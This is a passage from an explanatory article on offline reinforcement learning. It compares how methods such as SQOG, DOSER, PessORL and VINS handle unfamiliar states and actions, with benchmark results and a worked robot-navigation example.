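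Their proof, for infinitely wide two-layer networks, limits how far the learned Q can differ from its value at the nearest recorded point, which rules out sudden spikes in the network's output. Their next step relies on the true Q being equally smooth, which the proof doesn't establish. If recorded routes pass on both sides of the cable square, X lies between familiar squares and so inside the hull of the recorded states. The values around it may be 9 while its true value is 0.

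The resulting algorithm, SQOG, adds noise η to a recorded action and trains the Q-function to give the altered action the same value as the original:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a+\eta)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

Q̄ is the current prediction, held fixed, and β sets the weight of the term. The term is very close to negative sampling with λ set to zero and noise added to the action instead of the state. VINS assumes that a small departure from the data makes things worse, while SQOG assumes it makes little difference.

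Yao and colleagues trained on a million samples from an inverted double pendulum, where each action is a single number between −1 and 1. At the two most frequent states in the dataset, they compared Q with returns from actual runs, at intervals of 0.01 across the action range. The action with the highest true value was in a range with little data, inside the hull at one state and just outside it at the other. TD3+BC estimated the values in those ranges poorly, while SQOG was accurate in most cases. This is direct evidence that caution can make a method miss good actions, but it comes from only two very familiar states and one-dimensional actions.

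SQOG averaged a return of 70.7 over 12 standard robot datasets, compared with 58.2 for TD3+BC and 61.8 for CQL. It scored 100.6 on hopper-medium to TD3+BC's 59.3, but was slightly behind on walker2d-medium, 82.9 to 83.7. Returns like these don't measure how much of the improvement came from more accurate values.

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes DOSER, a method that sorts unfamiliar actions by where they lead. DOSER trains one diffusion model on the recorded actions and another on the recorded states. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, usually less accurately on inputs unlike its training data. DOSER therefore adds noise to an action or state, uses the corresponding model to restore it, and classes it as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the restoration error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the dataset.

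For each OOD action, a dynamics model predicts the next state. The action counts as beneficial if that state is familiar and its value is at least as high as that of the state the best familiar action would lead to. Training pushes every other OOD action towards the lowest value possible in the task. For a beneficial action, the target is

$$\eta\,\big(Q(s,a^*)+V(s'_{\text{new}})-V(s'_{*})\big),$$

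where a\* is the best familiar action, s′\* is the state it leads to, s′_new is the state the new action leads to, and η is now a weight.

Suppose the robot could hop straight from A to C, a move that no recording shows. C is familiar and has a value of 10, compared with 9 at B, so the hop is beneficial. The convergence proof requires η to be no larger than the discount factor. With η at 0.9, the target for the hop is 0.9 × (8.1 + 10 − 9) = 8.19. This is below the hop's correct value of 9 but above the 8.1 for walking to B, so the agent would still choose the hop.

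But DOSER treats a move to D as detrimental no matter how good D is, because D is unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues consider value estimates at OOD states too unreliable to use. DOSER therefore relaxes pessimism about actions but not about states.

Once the detector had identified unfamiliar (OOD) actions, treating good ones differently from bad ones evidently improved scores only modestly on nine robot datasets. DOSER averaged 93.2, and a version that penalised all OOD actions alike averaged about 91.6. The largest improvement was 4.2 points, on halfcheetah-medium-replay, and the improvement on walker2d-medium-expert was 0.1.

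### PessORL's results on expert data

PessORL did well on mediocre data but much worse on some of the four datasets recorded from experts. The table shows the returns and spreads that Li and colleagues reported for all four.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | CQL | PessORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-expert | 94.22 ± 1.09 | 80.19 ± 14.55 | 71.33 ± 20.16 |
| ant-expert | 73.57 ± 3.28 | 59.04 ± 20.66 | 60.54 ± 17.83 |
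| hopper-expert | 109.82 ± 1.44 | 104.41 ± 10.26 | 110.67 ± 8.60 |
| walker2d-expert | 60.66 ± 2.26 | 105.55 ± 2.91 | 109.37 ± 4.94 |

Cloning also beat PessORL on the medium-expert mixtures for HalfCheetah (37.04 to 24.33) and Ant (66.49 to 49.95). Li and colleagues believe that overly conservative values caused the poor results, because their objective sometimes sets the values of OOD states and actions too low. They also mention imprecise uncertainty estimates as a possible cause.

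The results don't isolate either cause. CQL has no penalty on unfamiliar states, yet it also scored below behavior cloning on all four of these HalfCheetah and Ant datasets. PessORL, which adds that penalty, scored higher than CQL on three of them, so the penalty probably isn't the main problem there. PessORL's average was lower than CQL's only on halfcheetah-expert, where the spreads of the two methods overlap widely.

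Chance may also explain part of the shortfall. If the spreads are standard deviations over the four seeds, the standard error of PessORL's average on ant-expert is about 9, and it scores 13 below cloning. Cloning is also hard to beat when nearly every recorded action is good, and a method that departs from those actions can score lower without underestimating any values.

Low values don't necessarily lead to bad actions. Lowering every Q by 20 leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so excess pessimism does harm only if it changes the order of the actions. One could isolate the cause by training on halfcheetah-expert with several strengths of the state penalty, keeping CQL's penalty fixed, and comparing the order of the predicted values with the achieved returns at each strength.

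### Would better values repair the behaviour?

An agent can have a good value function and still act badly. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compared three possible sources of failure: the value function, the method that turns it into a policy, and the policy's actions in states it encounters only after training.

They first varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy separately, in 15,488 training runs across eight environments. The method for obtaining the policy often mattered more than the method for learning the values. One common method, AWR, imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high values. Another, DDPG+BC, adjusts the policy's actions to raise Q while keeping them near the recorded ones. With the same value-learning method, AWR scored 99 and DDPG+BC scored 191 on data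 from a simulated walker that had explored widely. The main exception was a large maze with rare rewards, where value learning mattered more.

The second experiment is more relevant to unfamiliar states. Park and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the policy's actions and those of a near-optimal expert on the training states, on held-out states from the same dataset, and on the states that the policy itself visited. They then let agents trained offline with IQL continue learning online in six tasks.

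In many of the tasks, the error fell on the visited states but stayed flat on the training and held-out states. The error on the visited states was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn good actions on familiar states, and that a main bottleneck is how well the policy generalises to the states it reaches in use.

The value function may still be at fault. Online training can correct values at newly visited states, and those corrections could have improved the policy. The error measure is also imperfect because two very different actions may be equally good.

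A further test kept the Q-function fixed. During each run, the agent adjusted the policy's action a little in the direction that raised Q:

$$a\leftarrow a+\beta\,\nabla_aQ(s,a),$$

where β is now the step size. This one-line change improved results on many of eight tasks, as did a version that kept training the policy on the states it visited. Since Q didn't change, it must already have held useful information about those states that the policy hadn't absorbed. What helped was the order of the actions at each state, not a low value for the state as a whole.

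Suppose the robot has slipped onto a side square, and its Q-function gives 8 for moving back and 7 for going on. If training lowers both numbers by 5, V falls by 5, but the robot still moves back. If the numbers were 7 and 8 instead, the robot would wrongly go on both before and after the change. A lower state value can affect which action the agent chooses only if the agent compares the states it could reach next, as VINS does, or if the value is used in a target for some action. PessORL does neither, so its penalty on unfamiliar states affects the policy only indirectly.

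Collecting data that covers more states may help more than adjusting the learned values. Park and colleagues compared datasets from experts whose actions contained different amounts of random noise. The noisier datasets contained worse actions but covered more states, and performance generally improved. They recommend favouring coverage over action quality, especially around states a good policy is likely to visit. Broader coverage also lets the value function learn from actual outcomes in more states instead of relying on a penalty's assumption about them.

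### Choosing a target for each purpose

If the aim is to keep an agent near known states, values should fall with distance from the data, as in VINS. This suits expert recordings and tasks in which mistakes are serious but correctable. The policy also has to compare possible next states, or the slope in V will have little effect. Underrating D by 2.2 is then acceptable, because the robot has a familiar route to the dock. Ranking every unfamiliar state below every familiar one is unnecessary, since the correction depends only on differences between neighbouring states.

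Accurate prediction requires a different target. An engineer deciding whether the robot can start from the right-hand side of the room needs V(D) to be 10 and V(X) to be 0. Deliberately lowering the values of unfamiliar states makes V(D) less accurate. The engineer can't get either number from the original recordings without further assumptions, and so needs trials, a trustworthy simulator or data with wider coverage.

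Preventing harmful overestimation does not require correcting most errors. At B, going straight leads to a state worth 10, so a planner ignores X as long as V(X) is below 10. Even a badly wrong value of 9 would do no harm there. For a state beside the first square of the 20-square path, the limit is only about 1.5, the value of the next square on the path. The target should therefore be an upper limit that depends on the alternatives at each state, which lets a good unfamiliar state such as D keep its value of 10.
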